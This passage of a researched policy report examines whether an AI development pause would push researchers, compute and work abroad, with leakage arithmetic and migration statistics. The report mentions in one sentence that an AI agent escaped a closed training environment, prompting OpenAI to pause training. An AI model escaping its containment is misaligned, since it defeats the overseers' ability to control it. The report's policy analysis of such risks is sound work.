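# Would AI researchers and companies move abroad if their country slowed AI development?

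## What a slowdown would forbid and what could move abroad

Frontier AI development means building AI models that match or surpass the best that now exist. A handful of companies do most of it, with the leaders in the United States and their closest followers in China. In 2026 the heads of several American companies and some members of the US Congress proposed slowing this work. Their main worry is that AI systems are taking over more and more of the job of building their successors, while methods for controlling them lag behind. A common objection is that researchers and companies would move abroad, and the country that slowed down would lose its industry without making anyone safer. No government has yet imposed such a limit, so the objection has never been tested directly.

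A slowdown is any binding limit on the pace of frontier development. A pause is the strictest kind, a halt to some or all of the work for a fixed or indefinite period. A pause is unilateral if a country or company stops without the others, and conditional if it stops only once the others join or starts again when they refuse.

Who would leave depends partly on whether the law requires the halt. The paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes four arrangements: developers stop voluntarily under public pressure; they agree among themselves to stop under certain conditions; they agree to stop if any model fails a shared auditor's tests; or the law requires them to test their models and stop if they find dangerous abilities. Under the first three, which are voluntary, a researcher who disagrees with the halt can look for an employer that hasn't joined it, so moving abroad is the obvious way out only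 when the law requires the halt.

### What the law could forbid

One way to slow AI development is to limit compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. A government could outlaw any training run above a set size. Smaller runs would stay legal, and so would work on better algorithms, which lets a later, smaller run match an earlier, larger one. A government could instead limit how each company uses its compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scheme in which companies would use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving about 5 per cent for making models more capable. Raising the customers' share to 100 per cent would turn the scheme into a pause. Even then, the group concedes, companies might stockpile training data for later, and their engineers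 could keep making existing models cheaper to run. Companies would still earn revenue, so they could keep paying most of their staff.

A ban on capability research at any scale goes much further, since it covers a person working at a whiteboard as well as a data centre. Companies could still sell their existing models, build applications and study safety, but safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix the two, and companies to always know more than the regulator. It proposes making companies publish what they do with their safety compute, so that any company using it for capability work would have to share the gains with every competitor. Because some of those competitors are foreign, the group hesitates to have the United States publish all its AI research if other countries don't do the same.

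A narrower rule would leave people free to do research but stop them from handing it to the newest AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for a legal "speed limit" of this sort in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Training runs of any size, research led by humans and commercial release would all stay legal. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) projects that the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, though both figures are highly uncertain. Moving a laboratory to another country would probably delay a company for longer than that.

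Finally, a slowdown could restrict the release of models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company releases an advanced model. A rule that covers only release gives researchers the least reason to leave, because they can still train models and use them inside the company. But *Alex Amadori's Shortform* argues that restricting deployment does not deal with catastrophic risk, so governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide.

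A government could also cap the level of risk instead of banning particular activities. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a cap of 1 per cent on the chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors with the same access as an employee. What is legal would then differ between companies and change over time. A developer that can't predict the assessors' verdict might consider moving abroad sooner than one that faces a fixed rule.

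Under most of these designs, people who have to stop one kind of work would have other work to do. The definition of "pacing" used by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, includes steering compute and talent towards serving customers, new applications or safety research when automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks and moved over 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. This is weak evidence about a long halt that staff did not want, because the delay was short, the company chose it, and the old work was due to resume.

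### What a frontier project needs, and how it crosses a border

Anyone who wants to continue the work abroad has to assemble six things there.

| Input | How it gets abroad | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A flight and a new job | Visas, families, employment contracts |
| Know-how (unpublished knowledge of how to build frontier models) | In the heads of people who move, or in conversation with people abroad | Secrecy agreements, export law, and the fact that no one person knows the whole process |
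| Chips | By freight, or by renting machines already abroad | Scarcity, export controls, the need for buildings and electricity |
| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | As a file | Company security |
| Capital | By bank transfer | Rules on foreign investment, and investors' doubts about the new location |
| Customers | They stay where they are and buy over the internet | Government orders that cut off access |

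Model weights are the easiest thing to move abroad. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are still far from secure against theft by a foreign state. A rival can also get part of the benefit without theft through distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers.

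The hard part of moving AI development abroad would be getting chips. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) cites the American attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s as an example of how governments have always struggled to control software, but AI also depends on scarce chips and very large data centres. Some chips do get past government controls. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm named Megaspeed, and that Huang said he had not known of it. Still, a team that left with its knowledge, a copy of the weights and plenty of money would need somebody abroad with a great deal of spare computing power.

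Customers are less mobile than internet access makes them seem, because a government can close off a market by decree. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Because the order was based on nationality, a similar rule during a pause could bar a foreign engineer from using an American model wherever the engineer lived.

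### Four outcomes that the debate runs together

Suppose the United States halts frontier training, and a year later someone abroad has a better model than any American company. This could happen in four quite different ways.

- **A researcher emigrates.** An engineer resigns in San Francisco and joins a laboratory in London or Abu Dhabi. If the engineer takes up some other kind of work there, the home country has lost a specialist but no frontier work has moved.
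- **A company relocates.** It transfers its training and its research teams to another country. A new legal address with the same people at the same desks would change little, unless the law followed the address.
- **Work or know-how moves while people stay.** The company gives the next training run to a foreign subsidiary, or its engineers log in to a data centre overseas. It might also license its weights to a foreign partner, or a former employee might advise one by video call.
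- **A foreign rival catches up.** It carries on with its own staff and its own chips, at the pace it would have kept anyway, and overtakes companies that are standing still.

Leakage is restricted work that people do abroad because of the rules at home. It can happen through emigration, relocation or the transfer of work. The leakage rate is the resulting rise in frontier work abroad divided by the fall at home. A rival that keeps catching up at its old pace doesn't add to leakage, because it would have done the same work without the pause. The distinction is less clear if the rival also wins customers from the paused companies and spends the income on extra research, but that research counts as leakage because the pause caused it.

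Much of the political argument is about rival countries catching up. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 for fear of losing ground to China, EconoTimes notes, and Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both outcomes could happen without any researchers moving abroad, so neither preventing emigration nor showing that researchers would stay would address these fears.

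The incentive to move also depends on how long a pause could last before a rival caught up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A halt would cut off both. A pause can therefore reduce frontier work abroad as well as drive work there. These figures are rough and come from proposals that the group drew up in about a week. If they are roughly right, a unilateral American pause would probably be short, because the group proposes that the United States speed up again once Chinese dominance looks imminent. Few people would move their families abroad for a halt that might end before they got visas, and a company would hardly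 have time to build a data centre.

### A pause in one state or region

A pause in a single US state would be far easier to escape than a national one. An engineer who moves from California to Texas needs no visa and is paid in the same currency. The company keeps its investors and customers, and can rent the same chips from the same cloud providers. It may not need to move anyone, because much of its computing could already be in another state. A pause in a single European Union country would be similarly easy for workers to escape, since EU citizens may work anywhere in the bloc.

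A state can make its rule harder to escape by applying it to companies that sell there as well as those that train models there. To avoid the rule, a developer would then have to give up the state's customers as well as move its laboratory. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The AI Futures Project thinks a state government could plausibly enforce some of the project's pacing proposals, though it does not work out how.

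If California paused AI development and work moved to Texas, Congress could extend the pause to the whole country, but most American law would not reach work that moved abroad. Congress could also cancel a state's pause. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. By December, however, none of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress would override stronger state laws.

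Moving between states is much easier than moving abroad, which also limits what state-level evidence can prove. If companies rarely leave a state over a strict rule, they would be even less likely to leave the country over a similar one. But frequent moves between states would be weak evidence that companies would go abroad to escape a national pause.

### The proposals of late 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, set out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, quickly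 agreed with the call to slow down.

OpenAI did temporarily pause the training and testing of its most capable models that same month, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. The two did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so the proposal does not yet contain a specific restriction that companies or researchers could move abroad to avoid.

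Anthropic began a voluntary version of its waiting period at about the same time. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland calculates that keeping up this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland would prefer a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, with an attempt to negotiate an international deal during the pause.

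The draft SAFE AI Act is the closest thing to a legal slowdown with support from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published its outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the draft as setting minimum rules that states may add to. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues interpret this power as broad enough to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other powers would take effect only after 18 months, which would give companies time to make arrangements abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed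 a stricter bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Neither bill is law, and as of early December 2026 no country or state has a pause in force.

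## The argument that a pause sends research abroad, and the arithmetic behind it

The claim that a pause would send AI research abroad predates the proposals of 2026. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made it in the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, when GPT-4 was the most capable model. Belrose thought a worldwide pause was out of reach because each country would gain so much by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating, and so considered a pause by only some Western countries. Belrose expected the researchers who cared least about safety to join laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely instead of moving. Belrose also expected governments there to try to attract AI investment while they had the chance, and other people to set up illegal laboratories inside the paused countries and train their models over the internet on foreign machines.

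Belrose did not estimate how many researchers would move abroad, and acknowledged that some of these predictions were probably wrong. Belrose also assumed that AI in the other countries would keep improving "at a steady but somewhat reduced pace", which implies that work abroad would not fully replace the work lost at home.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised the same worry in 2023 but still tentatively favoured a national pause set in law. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He would have liked the whole world to pause, but feared that campaigning for this would lead to rules in only some countries, and that many researchers would go elsewhere to build larger models. Yet he thought an American law against training runs beyond the current size would probably be good, even with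 weak enforcement at home, no progress on enforcement abroad and no limits on better chips or algorithms, because it would show other governments how seriously the United States took the danger. He had very low confidence in this judgement. He also guessed that a pause by executive order that the next president would probably cancel would be worse than nothing.

### Five premises

For emigration to defeat a pause, five things have to be true:

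1. Researchers want to continue the forbidden work, enough to move for it.
2. Another country will admit them and let them do it.
3. They can get compute and money there.
4. Their home government will not stop them.
5. What they then build is as dangerous as the work that the pause halted.

Each of these premises can hold for some researchers and countries and fail for others. Suppose that 40 out of 100 researchers would like to continue abroad, that half of them get visas, and that half of those with visas find an employer with spare chips. Ten people move, provided the home government lets them all go. If only a quarter of the 40 get visas, five people move. A critic can therefore weaken the argument a good deal without showing that any premise is completely false.

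Somebody who thinks that frontier AI could kill everyone has little reason to move abroad to build it. This fits Belrose's prediction that the least cautious researchers would be the ones to leave, but it also means that fewer people would want to continue, since those who agree with the pause would not.

Researchers could easily find a country with looser rules. The United States has some of the loosest technology rules in the world, but after an American pause, any country that had not joined would have looser rules on the paused research, however strict its other laws. Belrose thought the pause would draw in more countries by giving their governments a reason to promote AI research. It is harder to say how long these countries would keep allowing the research, because the country that paused would have a strong reason to press them to join.

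Belrose's argument about compute relied on rented foreign machines and falling prices. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar buys 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, so a long pause would get steadily easier to evade. Over a single year the gain is only about a third, and lower prices don't help a laboratory if export controls stop it from buying the chips.

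Remote work, which Belrose saw as an easy way round a pause, weakens the premise about the home government, because an engineer who stays in San Francisco and trains a model on a server abroad is still within reach of American police and courts. The authorities could punish that engineer more easily than someone who had emigrated, although they would have more trouble finding out. A whole company that wanted to leave would also need to replace its data centres, and might face a government determined to stop it.

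The last premise depends on who does the work. Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, such as which safeguards they install, how carefully they train a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, a little work by careless people could be more dangerous than a lot of work by careful ones, and Belrose expected foreign and illegal laboratories to be less careful. Vitalik Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and has sympathy for laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he objects to the reasoning that AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that "we" must therefore build it first. Without the assumption that "we" are the good guys, moving work abroad doesn't make it worse, though it may be just as dangerous as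 it was at home.

### The dispute over stopping alone

The argument resumed in autumn 2026, this time mostly over whether careful developers should stop while others carry on. The essayist Scott Alexander started it with his post *Against SURA*, short for "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, which says that companies that take the dangers seriously should stop, employees who do should quit, and countries that do should ban or heavily restrict AI progress. All three should act whether or not they expect their rivals to keep racing.

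Alexander contrasts two kinds of strategy. Plan A is to work for a global pause, and Plan C covers everything else. In Vitalik's summary of Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment (making AI's goals match human values) race ahead and widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They use their lead to make one AI as safe as they can, and release it just before the other companies catch up.

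Alexander thinks that Plan A is better but will probably fail, and that much of the hope therefore rests on Plan C, which only works if careful companies are ahead. If a country's companies are eight months ahead and stop early for eight months, they will have no lead left when a pause might be most valuable. Emigration would make this worse, since a rival that hired some of their staff would catch up in less than eight months. But Alexander's case against one country stopping alone would be much the same if every researcher stayed at home.

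Alexander's first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and the second is a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment. Alexander said this in a reply to Buterin, which Pace (2026) quotes in a critical response, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. In Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause keeps proposing that the United States and China both stop training new models, and an opponent keeps answering that China will race ahead while America pauses. The supporter would rather discuss whether China might refuse to sign, or sign and then cheat.

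The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander's post attacks the weakest form of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which a frontier company announces that it has stopped capability research. The halt may cover only its largest training runs, or small experiments as well. The company defines the halt in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and later works with other companies and governments to tighten it. Its staff keep their jobs and move to alignment and product work. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

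Irving is writing about companies, but a country could adopt two of the plan's features, and both would weaken the premise that researchers want to leave. People who keep their salaries and colleagues have less reason to look for work abroad. And if the halt ends unless other countries join, an engineer who wants to train larger models may do better to wait than to emigrate. Foreign governments would also gain less from recruiting, since refusing to join would soon end the halt and let the recruits' former employers compete again.

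The conditions are also the plan's weak point, because someone has to decide whether the others have really stopped, and the evidence will be ambiguous. Irving concedes this and argues, against Alexander, that companies are not necessarily easier to win over to a conditional pause than to an unconditional one, because they seldom act on ambiguous evidence. Governments might not act on it either. An engineer with a job offer from abroad would also be unable to tell whether the pause would last three months or three years.

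Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander for a different reason, but accepts that a global pause may never come and that it makes sense to prepare for its failure, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. Mowshowitz tentatively thinks that moderate calls to stop would probably help on balance even if the world ended up with Plan C, while extreme ones could do harm. Neither side estimates how many people would leave a country that paused.

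### Amodei's condition

*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and that he warns against delays by the United States alone. The company has held this position for some time. In June, CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that a real pause would require several large companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could check.

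The condition has more to do with rivals catching up than with migration, since Chinese developers could overtake American companies without hiring any Americans. If China did join, that fear would mostly go away and migration would matter more. Researchers in both countries would lose their frontier work at the same time, and any third country that had chips and was willing to admit them could try to hire them. A freeze between the two leaders would therefore need other countries to join, or some way to keep those countries from getting frontier-scale compute.

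Amodei doubts that a joint halt would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). He prefers measures that slow AI worldwide, including national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation. Researchers could still move abroad under the chip controls and limits on distillation, but they could accomplish less there.

### The leakage rate

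How much of a pause survives depends on the leakage rate, L, which is the rise in frontier work abroad that the pause causes, divided by the fall at home:

Net reduction = (1 − L) × fall at home

If L is zero, the pause reduces frontier work worldwide by as much as it does in the home country. If L is 100 per cent, the work has only moved abroad. If L is above 100 per cent, the pause has increased frontier work overall. L can also be negative, if foreign laboratories slow down because they have no new American models to distil.

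The idea comes from research on climate policy, where economists calculate carbon leakage in the same way, with emissions in place of frontier work. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies, most of them based on economic models. The estimates typically ranged from 5 to 25 per cent, and averaged 14 per cent where the country did not also tax the carbon in its imports. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) looked for leakage in company records, tracking the emissions of 1,122 multinational companies by region from 2007 to 2014. The European Union's carbon market covered 261 of these companies, which already had sites elsewhere and so could shift production more easily than most. The researchers found no evidence that the carbon market had moved emissions out of Europe.

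This is only mildly encouraging for supporters of a pause. The price of carbon in Europe was low for much of that period, and regulators gave many free permits to the industries most likely to leave. A pause would be a ban, which would give companies that want to continue a much stronger reason to leave. Researchers can also move far more easily than steelworks, although the data centres they need cannot.

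Carbon emissions can shift abroad, or "leak", without any factory moving. When one group of countries burns less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Similarly, if paused companies ordered fewer chips, foreign laboratories might get them sooner or more cheaply and do more frontier work with their existing staff. This leakage would be small if the paused companies kept buying chips to serve their customers, or if export controls stopped the spare chips from leaving the country.

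The comparison with carbon fails because the two kinds of leakage have different effects. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, so a leakage rate of 14 per cent leaves 86 per cent of the benefit. The danger from AI may depend less on the total amount of work than on how soon anyone, anywhere, builds a system that nobody can control.

### A worked example

A simple model shows why a tenth of the researchers need not take a tenth of the work with them. The numbers are invented for illustration, though the home country's large lead in compute resembles that of the United States. Let each country's output of frontier research be

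output = A × √(researchers × compute)

where A stands for know-how, or how much a laboratory gets out of given people and machines. The square root means that each input is worth less when the other is scarce. Doubling both doubles output, while doubling only the researchers raises it by about 41 per cent.

The home country has 100 researchers and 72 units of compute. The destination has 10 researchers and 5 units. With A equal to 1 in both places, output is about 84.9 at home and 7.1 at the destination. Then the home country stops all frontier work and 10 of its researchers move. The destination now has 20 researchers and the same 5 units of compute, so its output rises to 10. The destination gains 2.9 and the home country loses 84.9, so L is about 3.5 per cent.

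| What happens at the destination | Output there | L | Net reduction | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody arrives | 7.1 | 0% | 84.9 | 1.0 times |
| 10 researchers arrive | 10.0 | 3.5% | 81.9 | 1.4 times |
| They arrive and compute doubles | 14.1 | 8.3% | 77.8 | 2.0 times |
| They arrive and their know-how raises A by half | 15.0 | 9.3% | 76.9 | 2.1 times |
| They arrive, compute doubles and A rises by half | 21.2 | 16.7% | 70.7 | 3.0 times |

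The rate is low in the simplest case because the newcomers have too little compute. Each researcher had 0.72 units at home but has only 0.25 at the destination, where 20 people share 5 units. If output depended only on the number of researchers, the same ten people would take a tenth of the work with them, and L would be 10 per cent.

Raising A, the destination's know-how, by half has a slightly larger effect here than doubling its compute, because better methods make everyone there more productive, including the ten people who were there before. Whether ten emigrants could raise A that much depends on who they are and how far behind the destination is. If the researchers there already knew most of what the emigrants could teach them, the destination would gain little beyond the labour of ten more people.

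Leakage can come close to full only if the compute moves along with the researchers. If all 100 researchers left and the destination still had 5 units of compute, L would be about 19 per cent. If the home country's 72 units moved with them, L would be about 100 per cent. People who predict that a pause will simply relocate the industry are therefore assuming that the compute will move too.

Even when the leakage rate is low, the country that receives the researchers can speed up considerably. In the simplest case, only 3.5 per cent of the lost work reappears, but the destination works 41 per cent faster than before. If it would have needed 24 months at its old pace to reach the level where the home country stopped, it needs 17 months with the ten newcomers, and 12 if its compute also doubles. A low leakage rate can reassure a government that wants less frontier work in the world, but a government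 that fears a particular rival should look at that rival's speed and at whether the emigrants would go there at all.

### What the example leaves out

The model doesn't account for time. Emigrants need visas, and then months to learn how a new laboratory works. If ten people spent the first half of a one-year pause settling in and produced nothing, L over the year would be about 1.7 per cent instead of 3.5. Over a longer pause, the destination could build data centres for them, which would raise the rate. The emigrants' knowledge would meanwhile go out of date, though more slowly if the home country had stopped making discoveries.

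The model also leaves out what happens when the pause ends. Chips would have kept improving, and the paused companies might have bought many of them, so they could quickly make up some of the lost ground, though nobody knows how much. Belrose feared that such a sudden jump would be dangerous because researchers would have little time to find faults in one AI model before the next arrived. The net reduction in the table is the fall in work during the pause, and the final delay to dangerous AI could be much smaller.

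In the example, all researchers are equally good, but real researchers vary in ability. If each of the ten who leave does the work of three average colleagues, L rises from 3.5 to about 7.6 per cent. Foreign laboratories would presumably try to hire such people first. But the researchers who most want to leave may not be the ones these laboratories most want, and if well-paid safety work kept the best researchers busy during a pause, the laboratories could be left with mainly weaker candidates.

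With real data, the easiest mistake would be to count growth abroad that would have happened without the pause. Suppose the destination had already ordered enough chips to double its compute. Its output would then have risen from 7.1 to 10 without any pause, and the ten newcomers raise it further, to 14.1. Only the second increase is leakage, so L is about 4.9 per cent. Comparing the destination's output before and after the pause would give 8.3 per cent, because it would include the growth from the chips already ordered.

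## Counts of where AI researchers work and where they move

How much frontier work would move abroad depends on how many researchers would leave, what they know and where they would go. Several groups count AI researchers and track their moves between countries. Their figures come from years when frontier work was legal everywhere, but they give an idea of how many researchers a country could lose and how readily researchers have emigrated so far.

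### How the counts work

The best-known counts use papers accepted by the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest and most prestigious meeting in the field. They record where each author took a first degree, went to graduate school and works now. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, used this method for its Global AI Talent Tracker. The country of the first degree serves as a proxy for the country of origin. In an early note on its method, MacroPolo (2019) conceded that the proxy is imperfect, since someone born in China who went to college in the United States can be counted as coming from the United States. The first samples were also small. One estimate was based on 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames and had a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points.

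A more serious problem is that many people in frontier laboratories do not publish. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies released over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and the most capable models are also the least transparent. An engineer who knows how to rescue a failing training run may not have written a conference paper for years. The Economist points out that this affects America and China unequally. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies are more open about their models, while America's leading talent increasingly works in secretive laboratories. Conference counts therefore probably understate the American share of the people who matter most for a pause.

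Online job profiles include people who never publish. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records from 58 countries and identifies AI jobs by keywords in titles and descriptions. Keywords can't distinguish an engineer who trains frontier models from one who builds a bank's chatbot. The study also includes only moves between companies headquartered in the same market, so it contains almost nothing about emigration. It would classify an engineer in Google's London office as working for an American company.

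Visa records are a third source. They list foreign workers' employers and occupations but leave out citizens and permanent residents, and they record arrivals much better than departures.

Counts of AI researchers vary widely with the definition used. The data firm Digital Science counts 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Another data firm, Zeki, counted 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States for Stanford HAI. Most people in either count have never worked on a frontier model.

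### Where top researchers trained and where they work

Two groups have repeated MacroPolo's count for NeurIPS 2025. The Economist traced almost 4,000 authors from 600 randomly chosen papers. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, published by the Carnegie Endowment) traced 10,280. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives MacroPolo's original figures for the earlier years. Where studies differ, the table shows the range.

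| Share of NeurIPS authors (per cent) | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59 | 42–46 | 32–34 |
| Work in China | 11 | 27–28 | 37–41 |
| Took first degree in China | 29 | nearly 50 | 51–60 |
| Work in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 33–37 | 57–58 | 68–69 |

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that Carnegie China put China's share of top AI talent in 2025 at 40.6 per cent and the United States' at 34.2 per cent. Carnegie China put the American share in 2022 at 46.4 per cent, whereas MacroPolo put it at 42, so a gap of a few points between studies means little, but all the studies show the same direction of change. Europe has slipped too. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the leading group in Carnegie China's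 ranking of institutions.

Very little of China's rise involves people leaving America. China trains more researchers than it used to, and more of them stay at home from the start. Under a pause, their work would count as a rival catching up rather than as leakage. Top researchers everywhere seem to have become less mobile. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that 42 per cent of them worked abroad in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019.

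The United States still depends heavily on foreign AI researchers. Among authors at American institutions in 2025, The Economist found that roughly 35 per cent had a Chinese first degree and about as many had an American one, so nearly two-thirds took their first degree abroad. That share was 69 per cent in 2019. In 2022 it was about 63 per cent, with Chinese graduates making up 38 per cent of the total, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and many of these people will have become American citizens.

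Visas are a smaller obstacle to emigration than they appear. An American-born engineer would need one to continue frontier work in another country, but many foreign-born engineers in the United States could return to a country where they already have the right to live. However, only a few of those countries have a laboratory with enough chips to employ them.

### How many leave

The most useful stay rate comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, who followed up on MacroPolo's 2019 sample, which included exactly 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of those still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or postdoctoral posts.

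Losing 13 people out of 100 over six years is about 2.3 per cent a year. The sample is small, so the true stay rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 per cent. The observed rate of 87 per cent is still close to the long-run figure of around 90 per cent for Chinese students who came for doctorates, despite visa delays, a pandemic, and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed.

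Figures from The Economist seem to show far more people going home. In 2025, 28 per cent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees were back in China, up from 12 per cent in 2019. But that group includes people who studied in Europe or elsewhere, and people who went home straight after graduating. The figures also overstate the share who return because they cover only people who still publish, which leaves out Chinese graduates who join secretive American laboratories but includes those who become professors in Beijing.

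Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers named on the seven main papers from DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that released the R1 model in January 2025. Of those who had worked in more than one country, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States also went back. DeepSeek therefore looks like an even stronger case of return, but the data cover only people who wrote papers with a Chinese company. If 1,000 researchers had gone to America and 900 had settled there, few of those 900 would appear in DeepSeek's author lists. Measuring how likely researchers are to leave requires tracking everyone who was there at the start, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

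Their study follows people who were already established in 2019, so it provides little information about those who arrived later or never came. It would also count a researcher who left and returned before 2025 as having stayed.

### Net flows since 2024

Stanford HAI publishes net flows (arrivals minus departures) from Zeki's data for 21 countries. The figures are 12-month rolling averages. Each is a multiple of 1/12, so they are almost certainly average numbers of people per month, and multiplying by 12 gives an approximate total for the year.

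| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net flow per month, 2025 | Approximate net flow over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 | +310 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +5.2 | +60 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 | −85 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 | −30 |
| France | 18,820 | +0.1 | 0 |
| India | 50,460 | −16.9 | −200 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +3.1 | +35 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +2.6 | +30 |

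The United States still gains slightly more people than it loses. At the peak in 2022, its net gain was 324.6 a month, or nearly 3,900 over a year. Stanford HAI describes the change as a collapse in the number of people moving to America, down 80 per cent in the last year alone. Some of that drop could reflect a delay in the data, if a move only becomes visible once the person publishes from the new address. Net figures also don't show how many people move in each direction. A gain of 26 could mean 30 arrivals and four departures, or 500 arrivals and 474 departures.

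The eight European Union countries in the data lost about one person a month between them, so Europe was roughly in balance. The Gulf states gained only about 70 people over the year, though each grew by about 1 per cent from a small base. On these numbers, neither region was absorbing researchers on nearly the scale that a mass departure from America would require. Their capacity might grow quickly if governments there saw an opening, as Nora Belrose expected them to.

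Zeki's data leave out China. The nearest substitute is a Stanford study of all sciences, described in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. It found that the number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from abroad rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Very few non-Chinese researchers move there. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, although China had introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants. If researchers did leave the United States during a pause, those who went to China would probably be mostly Chinese.

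### Senior people who moved

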